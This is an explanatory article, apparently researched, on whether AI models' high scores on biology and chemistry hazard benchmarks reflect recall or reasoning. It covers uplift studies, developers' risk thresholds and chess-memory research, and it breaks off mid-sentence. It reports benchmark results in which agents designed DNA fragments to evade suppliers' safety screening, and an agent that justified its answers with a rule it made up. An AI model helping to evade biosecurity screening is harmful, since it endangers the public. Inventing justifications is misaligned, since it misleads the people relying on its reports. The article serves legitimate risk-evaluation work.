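# Telling retrieval apart from reasoning when language models show hazardous expertise

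## What is the difference between retrieval and reasoning, and why does it matter for danger?

Companies that build the most capable language models run hazard evaluations, which test the models for knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern biology, chemistry or computer security, and current models score well on many of them. A model can answer a question correctly through retrieval, which means recalling material stored during training, or through reasoning, which means following steps that would also work on cases it was not trained on. Psychologists drew a similar distinction between memory and problem solving in human experts long before language models. The distinction matters to anyone who has to judge from a test score how dangerous a model is.

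The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. Some people remember this from a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Others work it out by noticing that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 make 101, and that there are fifty such pairs. An examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell whether a person remembered it or worked it out.

Changing the question helps distinguish reasoning from retrieval, up to a point. If we ask for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 137, the person who knows only the anecdote is stuck, while the person who understands the pairing gets 9,453. But so does someone who remembers the formula n(n + 1)/2 from school and can't say why it is true. That formula does not directly apply to 4 + 7 + 10 and so on up to 100, but pairing still works (4 and 100 make 104, 7 and 97 make 104) and gives 1,716. Using a skill learned on one kind of case to solve a different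 kind is called transfer, and it is better evidence of reasoning than any number of repeats of the original question. It is not proof, because many people have also memorized the general formula for sums of this type.

### What a model stores

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, including web pages, books, journal articles and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and, for many current models, on problems whose solutions a program can check.

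A trained model stores what it learned from its training text across its parameters, rather than as separate documents. How much it retains of a passage depends heavily on repetition. It may reproduce word for word a famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages, but retain no usable trace of a fact mentioned once in an obscure article. Models also learn things that are not passages, such as which words tend to go together, the order of steps in a titration, or the layout of a proof. Retrieval means recalling any of this stored material. It does not include searching the web or a database, which many AI products also do.

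Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident when a research group publishes a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), other people copy the questions into papers, forums and code repositories, and the next round of data collection includes those copies. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, like the person who knew the Gauss anecdote. But contamination only makes recall possible. A model that was trained on a question might still be able to solve it from scratch, just as a person can know both the anecdote and the pairing trick.

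### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who evaluate models, sorts the ways of reaching a right answer into three classes instead of two.

In their scheme, memorization means reproducing a token sequence from training with "near token-exact fidelity". It usually fails once the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a multiple-choice question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is the appeal to ignorance, and a reader who has never met the term could not derive it from the question.

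Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" for associations between tokens that survive paraphrase and minor changes, which is confusing because the word usually means understanding. In one of their sample questions, a character wants to go where the people are, and the right option is "populated areas". The association between the two phrases is enough to pick out that option without a chain of steps. Such associations can be stronger in one direction than the other. The guide cites the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B answers correctly when asked from A to B but fails when asked from B to A.

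Reasoning, the remaining class, is a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, through intermediate concepts. The guide's sample question describes a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their later schooling. The study's report concludes that a similar programme would do the same for all children. To find the flaw, a solver has to work out what the conclusion assumes and check each answer option against that assumption. The correct option is that many of the other children have already had a different kind of early education.

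The guide also states this definition formally. Given a question x, the solver applies an operation to x to get an intermediate result s₁, applies another operation to s₁ to get s₂, and so on. It stops at the first result sₖ that passes a test for being finished, written H(x, sₖ) = 1. The process is a search because the choice of the next step and the decision to stop both depend on the results so far, not merely because it has several steps.

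Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits the pattern. For 1,071 and 462, you divide the larger by the smaller and keep the remainder, 147. You then divide 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and 147 by 21, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Another pair might need ten divisions, and you can't know how many it needs without, in effect, doing them.

The example also shows why the classes overlap. Most people who use Euclid's method recall the procedure and apply it to new values, which takes adaptive steps. The person who put 137 into a remembered formula did something similar with less adaptation, since that formula takes the same few operations whatever the number. Neither case is pure retrieval, because the solver had not memorized the particular answer, but neither shows that the solver could handle a problem without a memorized procedure. Much professional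 expertise falls between retrieval and reasoning, and much of what language models do very probably does too.

Nwadike and colleagues draw the three classes as nested rings, with memorization as a degenerate case of comprehension and comprehension as the base on which reasoning builds. A question's class depends on how much similar material the model saw in training. In their example, a model that has seen three word problems like those in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, may still need real problem solving for the fourth. After ten thousand, the next one can be closer to muscle memory. They call this task contamination, meaning that the training data contained examples of the task but not the test question itself. In dataset contamination, which is more severe, the training data contained the test question or something very close to it, so the test measures only memorization.

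So whether a question requires reasoning depends on who is answering it. A bright child has to work out the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, which a mathematics teacher can recall. The guide is less careful about this when it sorts its sample questions by what each one seems to require, since a model that met the preschool question in training could answer it from memory. The sorting does not affect the guide's main conclusion that accurate final answers do not show how a model reached them. Claiming that a model reasons therefore requires evidence about its process.

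Comprehension, the middle class, causes most of the trouble in practice. Memorization is fairly easy to expose by rewording the question, but a model that comprehends the material can still answer. It can therefore pass a paraphrase test while relying on stored associations that would not help with an unfamiliar problem.

### Does recalled public material add to the danger?

Suppose a model scored high on a chemistry hazard evaluation entirely by recalling textbooks and journal articles from its training data. One view is that such a model adds little danger, because anyone with access to a good library could have found the same information. On this view, the worrying model is one that reasons, because it could work out why a procedure failed in circumstances that no article describes, or combine two findings that nobody had put together.

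OpenAI's risk policies use this argument. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, tracks a capability closely only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools that existed in, for example, 2021. A companion document written to meet legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts models into risk tiers. A model belongs in the lowest tier for biology and chemistry if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". One of the examples for that tier is gathering public information within a single field.

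The weak point of the public-information argument is its assumption that the person asking "could have found" the information. The public library has everything a pupil needs for a school chemistry exam, but schools still employ chemistry teachers because beginners need help using that material. A beginner doesn't know what to search for, can't tell which of twenty articles matters or is out of date, and may not understand the right one after finding it. A model that only recalls can still gather scattered material, select from it and explain it plainly to people who could not have done any of that themselves. The public-information argument considers only whether the information is new to the world, not whether it is new to the person asking.

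Measuring uplift can partly settle which side is right. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An exam score for the model alone does not measure it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models add to internet access for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. In one condition, participants could use the internet but no language models, and had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. In the other, they had the internet plus a choice of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tasks came from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. All were done at a computer, and the longest had a limit of 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy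 answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer coding and problem-solving tasks, and each of them worked in only one condition.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), reported in the headline result as being 4.16 times as accurate. This is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is large by either measure, but most answers were still wrong.

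The gap was wider on some individual tests. Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Experts without models scored 22.2% and 31.0% on the same tests, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer. On a test of molecular biology, the experts still outscored the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%.

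These numbers are evidence against the simple form of the public-information argument. Both groups had plenty of time and access to the public internet, but the internet group still got most answers wrong because they could not find or could not use whatever relevant information was there.

These results do not show that retrieval was what helped, since a model that reasoned well would produce the same gap. The one benchmark on which models made no difference offers weak evidence that retrieval mattered. In this long virology task, every participant received the published paper on which the task was based, and the scores were statistically similar (58.2% without models and 53.4% with them). Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the models' value on the other benchmarks came from finding and selecting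 material, as we would expect from the reply to the public-information argument. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out a required part of the task's instructions, models refused some of the requests, and the models did not have the paper that the participants had.

Participants mostly credited the models with explaining concepts and finding information, but Zhang and colleagues think error correction may account for more of the gain. Of the novices with models, 93.5% reported using them for research and 80.5% for direct answers to key questions. Asked what helped most, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% finding information and 12% spotting errors. Language models then coded the participants' written answers without knowing who had had help. In those answers, access to a model raised the rate of major error correction by 37 percentage points and produced no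 significant change in independent explanation or research. The interval around the 37 points runs from about 6 to 67, so this is weak evidence. Correcting a mistake in a particular attempt sounds more like reasoning than recall, although a common mistake can have a well-known remedy.

Models working alone often beat the people they were helping. On the molecular biology test they scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices who used them. The study therefore probably understates how much those models, which date from the first half of 2025, could have helped a more practised user. But it could also overstate the uplift, because ten people supplied all the written and multiple-choice results, everyone knew which condition they were in, and nobody used laboratory equipment.

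Contamination occurred among the human participants, a few of whom found questions from two of the benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online. The organisers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Pages that participants can find with a search engine may also be in a model's training data, and asking the model to ignore them would not solve the problem.

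### Known threats and new ones

The large developers publish thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, two of the three largest draw their main line between help with known threats and help in creating new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 2026, has separate entries for "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production. OpenAI describes its High level as capabilities that could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm, and its Critical level as capabilities that could open new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, does not divide the field this way.

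| Developer | Help with known threats | Help in creating new threats | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons and use them | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | For novel weapons: for example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Critical: an expert could develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | For High: tools available in 2021 |
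| Google | No separate threshold; a single critical level covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" | No separate threshold | A world without generative AI |

The two middle columns differ as much in the people involved as in the threats. For known threats, the frameworks focus on beginners. For new ones, Anthropic describes a well-funded team with recent doctorates from leading programmes, which could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 to match the danger it is concerned about more closely. Google instead sorts by the attacker's resources and the size of the harm, and in April 2026 it added a lower level for significant but not severe attacks.

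None of these documents exempts a model because its knowledge came from memory. The thresholds for known threats depend on what a beginner could do with the model but not without it, and fluent recall with clear explanation might be enough to cross them. For a new threat, there is no written answer to recall, so a model that substitutes for a leading specialist has to do what the specialist does when the literature has no answer. The model would still draw on recalled knowledge for that work, but a score based on recall is weak evidence of whether it can do the rest.

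Retrieval corresponds only loosely to known threats, and reasoning to new ones. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention, even for a threat that may already be known. Help with something known can also require reasoning. For example, a school textbook may list five reasons why crystals fail to form, but a pupil needs to know which one applies to the beaker at hand. OpenAI divides such cases between its two lower tiers. It puts fixing "common failure modes" in the lowest tier, and help that lets a beginner troubleshoot accurately and successfully in the one above.

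Developers are already applying these thresholds to real models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry. This doesn't establish that they help beginners create known threats, since OpenAI has in the past treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the higher Critical level in computer security, because with the right tools it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them.

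For biology and chemistry, the routine evidence is still mostly test scores, including scores on proxy benchmarks, which are public tests of knowledge close to the dangerous kind. OpenAI says that some of its pre-deployment tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that doing well on them doesn't show that the model has reached it.

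## How much of a biology or chemistry hazard score can come from memory?

Nearly all of a model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), one of the most common proxy benchmarks, can come from memory. Released in March 2024, WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. A consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies developed the questions and removed sensitive material before publishing them. Researchers use the benchmark to measure how much hazard-related knowledge a model has and to test methods for making models "unlearn" it, but it does not test whether a model could carry out a dangerous task.

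*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists WMDP under "hazardous-knowledge recall". Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, scored 84% on the biology questions and 66% on the chemistry questions. Contamination is a risk because anyone can download the questions. When an outside firm chose 120 further questions for experts to review, it left out any that appeared word for word in WMDP.

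Developers still use WMDP's chemistry questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with 12 other open-weight models. Their scores on these questions ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. The software gave each model a question with four options, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token, without having it write anything. A model can do some reasoning within a single prediction, but it could not write out the steps of a long solution in this test. The scores therefore depend mostly on what the models had stored.

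### Right answers without the question

A model can also answer WMDP questions correctly without knowledge or reasoning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right.

People who write tests tend to add qualifications to the right answer to make sure it is right, and they take less trouble over the wrong ones. Suppose a school science quiz offers the options "it is cold", "it is hard", "it contains salt" and "water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it". Most people would choose the last one without seeing the question.

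O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the answer options for every biology question but not the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. It is unlikely that they scored this well mainly because they had memorized the published options and answers, since the training data of the highest scorer, Llama 3.3, reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly, compared with about 20 if they had chosen at random. O'Brien and colleagues call the remaining 868 questions the robust version. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that each model guessed between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions correctly, which is not far above chance. These scores are low partly because the subset excludes every question that all three models guessed correctly. Another model might pick up cues that these three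 missed.

This correction probably removes some good questions too. Someone who knows why ice floats can see that only one of the four options above makes sense, and can work out what the question must have been, so guessing from the options partly uses knowledge. A small model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on ordinary text scored 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the others. Models trained on text without most of this biology still got about half of the guessable ones right, so both knowledge and cues seem to have helped.

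The other correction hides the options from the model. The software scores each of the four answers separately, by how probable the model finds its text as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. For an answer a made up of n tokens, the score is the average log probability per token:

S(a) = [log p(a₁ | question) + log p(a₂ | question, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | question, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)] / n

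Without the division by n, long answers would nearly always lose, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole. Some questions make no sense under this scheme, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these, and dropping them leaves 1,076. The tested model can no longer compare the options with each other, and a long answer gets no advantage from its length, but an answer that sounds more like a textbook might still score higher. This version removes some of the guesswork, but it doesn't test reasoning, because the model has no chance to write out steps.

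Nova Premier, a strong model, scored 84%, or about 1,069 right answers. Even if it used cues to get all 405 guessable questions right, it must also have answered about 664 of the other 868 correctly, or 76%, so most of its score has to reflect something it knew. A score of 50% is much harder to interpret, because models have reached it without seeing the questions.

### How many questions need reasoning?

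Researchers have tried to count the questions that need reasoning in medical and general biology benchmarks, but not in hazard tests. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks and judged that only 32.8% were "reasoning-heavy" and that the rest mainly required factual recall.

Thapa and colleagues sorted the questions using PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text. They trained it to predict from a question's wording whether the question was mainly a matter of knowledge or of reasoning, using labels that experts had already given to every question in one of the benchmarks, MedXpertQA. On 100 held-out questions, half of each kind, PubMedBERT matched the experts' labels on 81. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently matched 79, so PubMedBERT did about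 as well as a person at a task on which people often disagree. On 100 questions from the other benchmarks, it agreed with an expert 85 times.

The classifier may partly be measuring question length. A formula that used only a question's word count got 72% of the labels right. The classifier tends to put medical exam questions with long patient descriptions in the reasoning group and short ones in the knowledge group. It put 97.7% of the questions from MedBullets, a set of long clinical cases, in the reasoning group, but only 3.8% of the medical questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test designed to resist web searches. Yet a short question can also require reasoning, as when someone who doesn't know the formula is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137.

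The headline figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks. MedMCQA supplies a third of the questions, and the classifier labeled only 8.5% of those reasoning-heavy. If each benchmark counted equally, the reasoning-heavy share would be about 41%.

The classifier's mistakes could make the share of reasoning questions look too high or too low. If it mislabelled 19% of each kind, as its test result suggests, many questions in the reasoning group would be knowledge questions, because there are more of those to mislabel. The true share of reasoning questions would then be nearer 22%. But on MedXpertQA the classifier put 68% of the questions in the reasoning group, while experts put 76% there, which suggests that it undercounts reasoning questions.

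Even with these adjustments, recall questions outnumber reasoning questions in the pool as a whole. How far this finding applies to WMDP is a matter of judgment. Of the 11 benchmarks, the health and biology part of MMLU, a general exam for language models, is probably the closest to WMDP in style, and only 11.7% of its questions counted as reasoning-heavy. A model may also have memorized the answer to a question that seems to require reasoning, as with Nwadike and colleagues' sample questions.

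### Questions from the laboratory bench

Two other widely used tests concern practical laboratory work. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is meant to test whether a model would be a useful biology research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning experiments. Hazard evaluations use its ProtocolQA section most often. The 108 questions in that section present published laboratory procedures, each with a deliberate error, and ask which correction would make the procedure work again.

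A model that has memorized a published procedure can find an error in an altered copy by comparing it with the original, just as someone who knows a bread recipe by heart will notice ten times the usual salt without knowing what salt does to dough. LAB-Bench questions also circulate online, where some novices in Zhang and colleagues' uplift study came across them.

ProtocolQA seems to measure something that WMDP misses. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova Premier scored 48% on ProtocolQA, compared with 34% for Amazon's previous model, but improved by only 2 points on WMDP's biology section and 3 on its chemistry section. This contrast is partly because the older model already scored 82% in biology on WMDP and had less room to improve.

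In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a harder version of ProtocolQA with the answer options removed, so that the model had to write its own correction (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Removing the options takes away the cues in them, but a model can still compare the faulty procedure with one it has memorized.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, was designed to measure knowledge that the literature leaves out. Virologists wrote questions, many with images, about experiments that go wrong, and tried to choose problems whose answers nobody could find online. The questions often rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

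In the format Reflection AI used, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing succeeds at most about once in 15 tries, and always choosing the longest statement would be a poor strategy. Individual statements could still contain cues about whether they are correct.

SecureBio has since written several similar tests. The scores below come from Reflection AI, which ran each model three times in its strongest reasoning mode, where it writes out intermediate steps before answering.

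| Test | Questions | Expert comparison | Beam | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200, select all correct statements | 33% beats the median expert | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 version, text only | 107, same format | Experts scored 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100, same format | 31% beats the median expert | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |
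| World-Class Biology | 96, written answers | 14% beats the average PhD biologist | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Neither the difficulty of the questions nor the supposed absence of their answers online is strong evidence that these results come from reasoning. Almost every chemist would fail a question on the melting point of an obscure compound, yet answering it takes no reasoning. "Unavailable online" means that a person who searched for a while could not find the answer. A model trained on a large part of the internet may still have stored a remedy from a student's thesis or a supplier's troubleshooting guide, or may combine several such sources into an answer. Reflection AI itself describes the virology test as a measure of "practical virology knowledge".

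World-Class Biology looks like a better test of reasoning. It gives the model a research scenario and asks for a written answer, which three other models grade against an expert's notes. The best score was lower than on the other three tests, as we would expect if recall helped less. But Reflection AI says these questions also need rare expert knowledge, and the lower score could just mean the questions are harder.

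### What do these scores say about risk?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined eight developers' biology tests. They concluded that the tests neither provided strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons nor ruled this out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

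Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. They objected to ProtocolQA because its errors are artificial and an attacker could look up the correct procedure. By mid-2025, models also scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks, which made it hard to tell strong models apart.

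Like OpenAI, they consider a low score reassuring but a high one "highly ambiguous". The difference between retrieval and reasoning helps explain why. A model that can't recall basic facts about a subject is unlikely to help much with it, but recalling them is only a small part of a real project. Even a low score is reassuring only if the test brought out the best the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that published reports often don't make clear whether a low score reflects a model's limits or a weak attempt to draw out its abilities.

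Ho and Berg found the other evaluations, including trials with human participants, hard to judge because developers disclosed little about them. In one of Anthropic's trials, the threshold for serious concern was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic did not report whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published no biology evaluations.

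McCaslin and colleagues, who cite the review, responded to the complaint about disclosure with STREAM, a reporting checklist they developed with advice from 23 experts. Its items include how many questions a test has, how the developer scored them, which version of the model took it, how people did on it, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can check and vouch for it. STREAM is for judging the reporting, not the test itself. No item in its summary checklist covers how much of a score could come from memory or contamination, so a report could satisfy every item without addressing that question.

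Reflection AI's report shows how practice has changed since then, at least at one company. It sets out the scoring rules and the limits of each test. Its comparison also includes models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, so both companies' models now have published biology scores. Chemistry testing has changed less. WMDP is the only test of chemical knowledge in the report's hazard section, so the evidence on chemistry depends more on recall than the evidence on biology does.

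The company also ran a small trial in which 20 people with no scientific education beyond school had five hours to write a plan for a demanding virology project. Their only help was either Beam or another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Both models had scored more than twice as high as experts on the virology questions, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, though one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 total.

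The models' knowledge could still be useful to beginners. The trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift over an internet search. The models may also have refused to help. In a separate test, Beam declined about 65% of high-risk biology requests. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running trials in real laboratories.

### Tasks without a published method

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks instead of questions to test agents, which are models that can run code and use other software over many steps. One task is to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a standard laboratory method could join. Another is to program a liquid-handling robot to join such fragments. The most sensitive is to design fragments that would pass suppliers' safety checks on orders. Liu and colleagues published the instructions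 for the first two tasks but withheld those for the third.

The benchmark is described as a measure of practical ability relevant to biosecurity. Agents earn partial credit for each criterion they meet, and refused attempts don't count. For comparison, biologists with programming experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks. Four of the eight models attempted all three tasks and refused only occasionally.

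| | Fragment design | Robot program | Evading order checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% | 39% |
| Human experts (average) | 33% | 20% | 22% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what has been published. Methods for designing and joining fragments are well documented, as is the robot's programming language, but the researchers say no published method exists for evading the checks. They conclude that models are good at applying established methods but weaker at "making conceptual leaps".

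The human scores give this some support. The experts found the robot program about as hard as evading the checks, so the models' lower scores on evasion do not simply show that it is harder for everyone. But the results cover only four models and leave out several of the strongest systems, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at evasion and Claude Opus 4 refused 90%. Liu and colleagues also write elsewhere in the paper that their tasks test capabilities "already documented in public literature", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one of them has no published method.

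These scores are also hard to interpret as measures of memory because agents could search the web during the robot and evasion tasks, and in the robot task they also had the manufacturer's instruction manual. A high score on the robot program may therefore show that a model can follow a manual it has just read, which differs from both recalling the procedure and inventing one. That skill is still useful. In a laboratory trial, programs from OpenAI's o4-mini-high joined DNA in all three runs after the model corrected errors that a human assistant reported.

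Reflection AI later ran two of the tasks on its 13 open-weight models, with stricter scoring for fragment design. Three models passed fragment design on every completed attempt, while the best average on evading the checks was 46.2%. On the evasion task, three other models graded the answers against a list of recognized approaches. Beam's answers often used approaches that were not on the list and got little or no credit. Those approaches may have been bad, but this kind of grading could also penalize a good approach missing from the list.

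### Working out function from data

*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests what a model can infer from data it is given. Its 111 tasks are built from published experiments on viruses, bacteria and toxins. In each task, the agent receives data files and has to work out a specific property, such as how stable a protein is or whether an antibody still binds to its target. A program checks the answer against a value derived from the same data. The agents had no internet access. Access to the full set of tasks is restricted, but a small sample is public.

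Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, getting 50.3% of the tasks it attempted right. The average across 22 combinations of model and agent software was 37.6%. OpenAI's models refused 31.4% of attempts and Anthropic's refused 24.6%, so the models were in effect scored on different sets of tasks. If refusals count as failures, Claude Opus 5 drops to 42.3% and xAI's Grok 4.6 ranks first with 44.1%. Wang and colleagues also chose tasks on which they had seen agents fail, so these scores understate how well agents handle biological data in general.

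Models without internet access can still recall what they learned in training. The data came from published studies, and some models may have been trained on the papers that report the answers. Of the 56 tasks on viruses, 20 concern coronaviruses, nearly all of them the virus that causes Covid-19, which has an enormous literature. Agents passed 44.4% of the virus tasks and 28.6% of the tasks on bacteria. Memory could account for some of that gap, but so could the type of data, since agents did much better with laboratory measurements than with protein structures or sequences. The two explanations are hard to separate because Wang and colleagues do not report how agents do on the questions without the data.

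Better recall would probably not have prevented two of the failures, because the agents already had the relevant facts in front of them. In one task, researchers had measured each protein's stability once with each of two enzymes, and the right approach was to average the two results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 took the lower number every time and justified this with a rule it had made up. In another task, two kinds of measurement disagreed about whether an antibody treatment still worked, and the correct answer was to wait for a further experiment. Claude Opus 5 rejected the treatment in all eight attempts, even though it often named the missing experiment. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, which came last overall, consistently chose to wait.

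## What did scrambled chessboards show about expert memory?

Psychologists who study human experts also have trouble telling memory from problem solving. A chess master who glances at a board and finds a good move may be remembering, calculating or both. One way to isolate the role of stored patterns is to test experts on scrambled material, meaning items from their field rearranged to destroy their usual structure. If the experts' advantage depends on familiar arrangements, it should shrink on scrambled material.

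In the best-known version of this experiment, a player looks at a chess position for a few seconds and then rebuilds it from memory on an empty board. The player does this first with positions from real games and then with pieces shuffled onto random squares.

### Real positions and shuffled ones

The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot made the first half of this experiment famous. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) lists his four subjects as the grandmaster Max Euwe, de Groot himself, an expert and an average player. They rebuilt each position about 30 seconds after seeing it.

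In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English edition of his 1946 thesis, de Groot reported that the players usually saw a position for two to five seconds. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the available points, the expert 68% and the average player 51%. Most points were for putting pieces on the right squares, and some were for knowing things such as which side had more pieces. On one board with 22 pieces, the four scored 22, 21, 16 and 9. The two weaker players sometimes had slightly longer to look, so the true gap may be larger. However, the study had only four participants, including de Groot, who designed it.

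De Groot concluded that the masters saw a position as a few "large complexes", such as a king sheltered by its pawns or several pieces working together. They often remembered what the pieces could do better than where they stood. Even a memory test can involve a good deal of reasoning. In one test, De Groot was himself the subject, and the experimenter had mistakenly set out a black pawn in place of a bishop. De Groot was sure that there must be a bishop somewhere, because nobody would play on in a serious game with a piece missing. He went through the squares where it might stand and rejected them one by one. On one square it would have attacked a pawn that he remembered as safe, and on another it would have stopped Black from castling (moving the king to shelter beside a rook). He finally allowed that the bishop might not be there.

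In *Perception in Chess*, the psychologists Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment and added shuffled boards. Dutch researchers had already tried shuffling, but nobody had published the results in detail. Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong club player (Class A in the American ratings) and a beginner. Half the real positions came from the middle of published games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and half from near the end, with 12 to 15. They made the shuffled boards by putting the pieces from real positions on random squares. The players looked at each board for five seconds and then took as long as they liked to rebuild it.

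The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look. The figures for shuffled boards come from *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, in which Gobet and Simon (1996) later read them off the published graph.

| Player | Middle game | Endgame | Shuffled middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
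| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

The master remembered four times as many pieces as the beginner from real middle-game positions. He did slightly worse than the beginner on shuffled positions, so his advantage can't have come simply from a better general memory.

The master's score of 16 pieces was well below those of de Groot's masters. He complained that some positions looked unreasonable and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine more positions from master games, none taken mid-exchange. The master placed 81% of the pieces correctly, compared with 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner.

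He also recognized the game behind four of those nine positions, each within a second. This is similar to contamination in a language model test, because he had seen those positions before. Yet he scored only slightly higher on those four (83%) than on the other five (79%). Nine positions and one player are limited evidence, but they suggest that his advantage came from patterns shared by many games rather than from memorizing these particular ones.

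### One board as five chunks

Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of elements that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognizes as one unit. Someone who reads English can glance at the word "chessboard" and write down its ten letters, because they only have to remember one word. The same ten letters in random order are much harder to remember.

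Take a middle-game position with 22 pieces:

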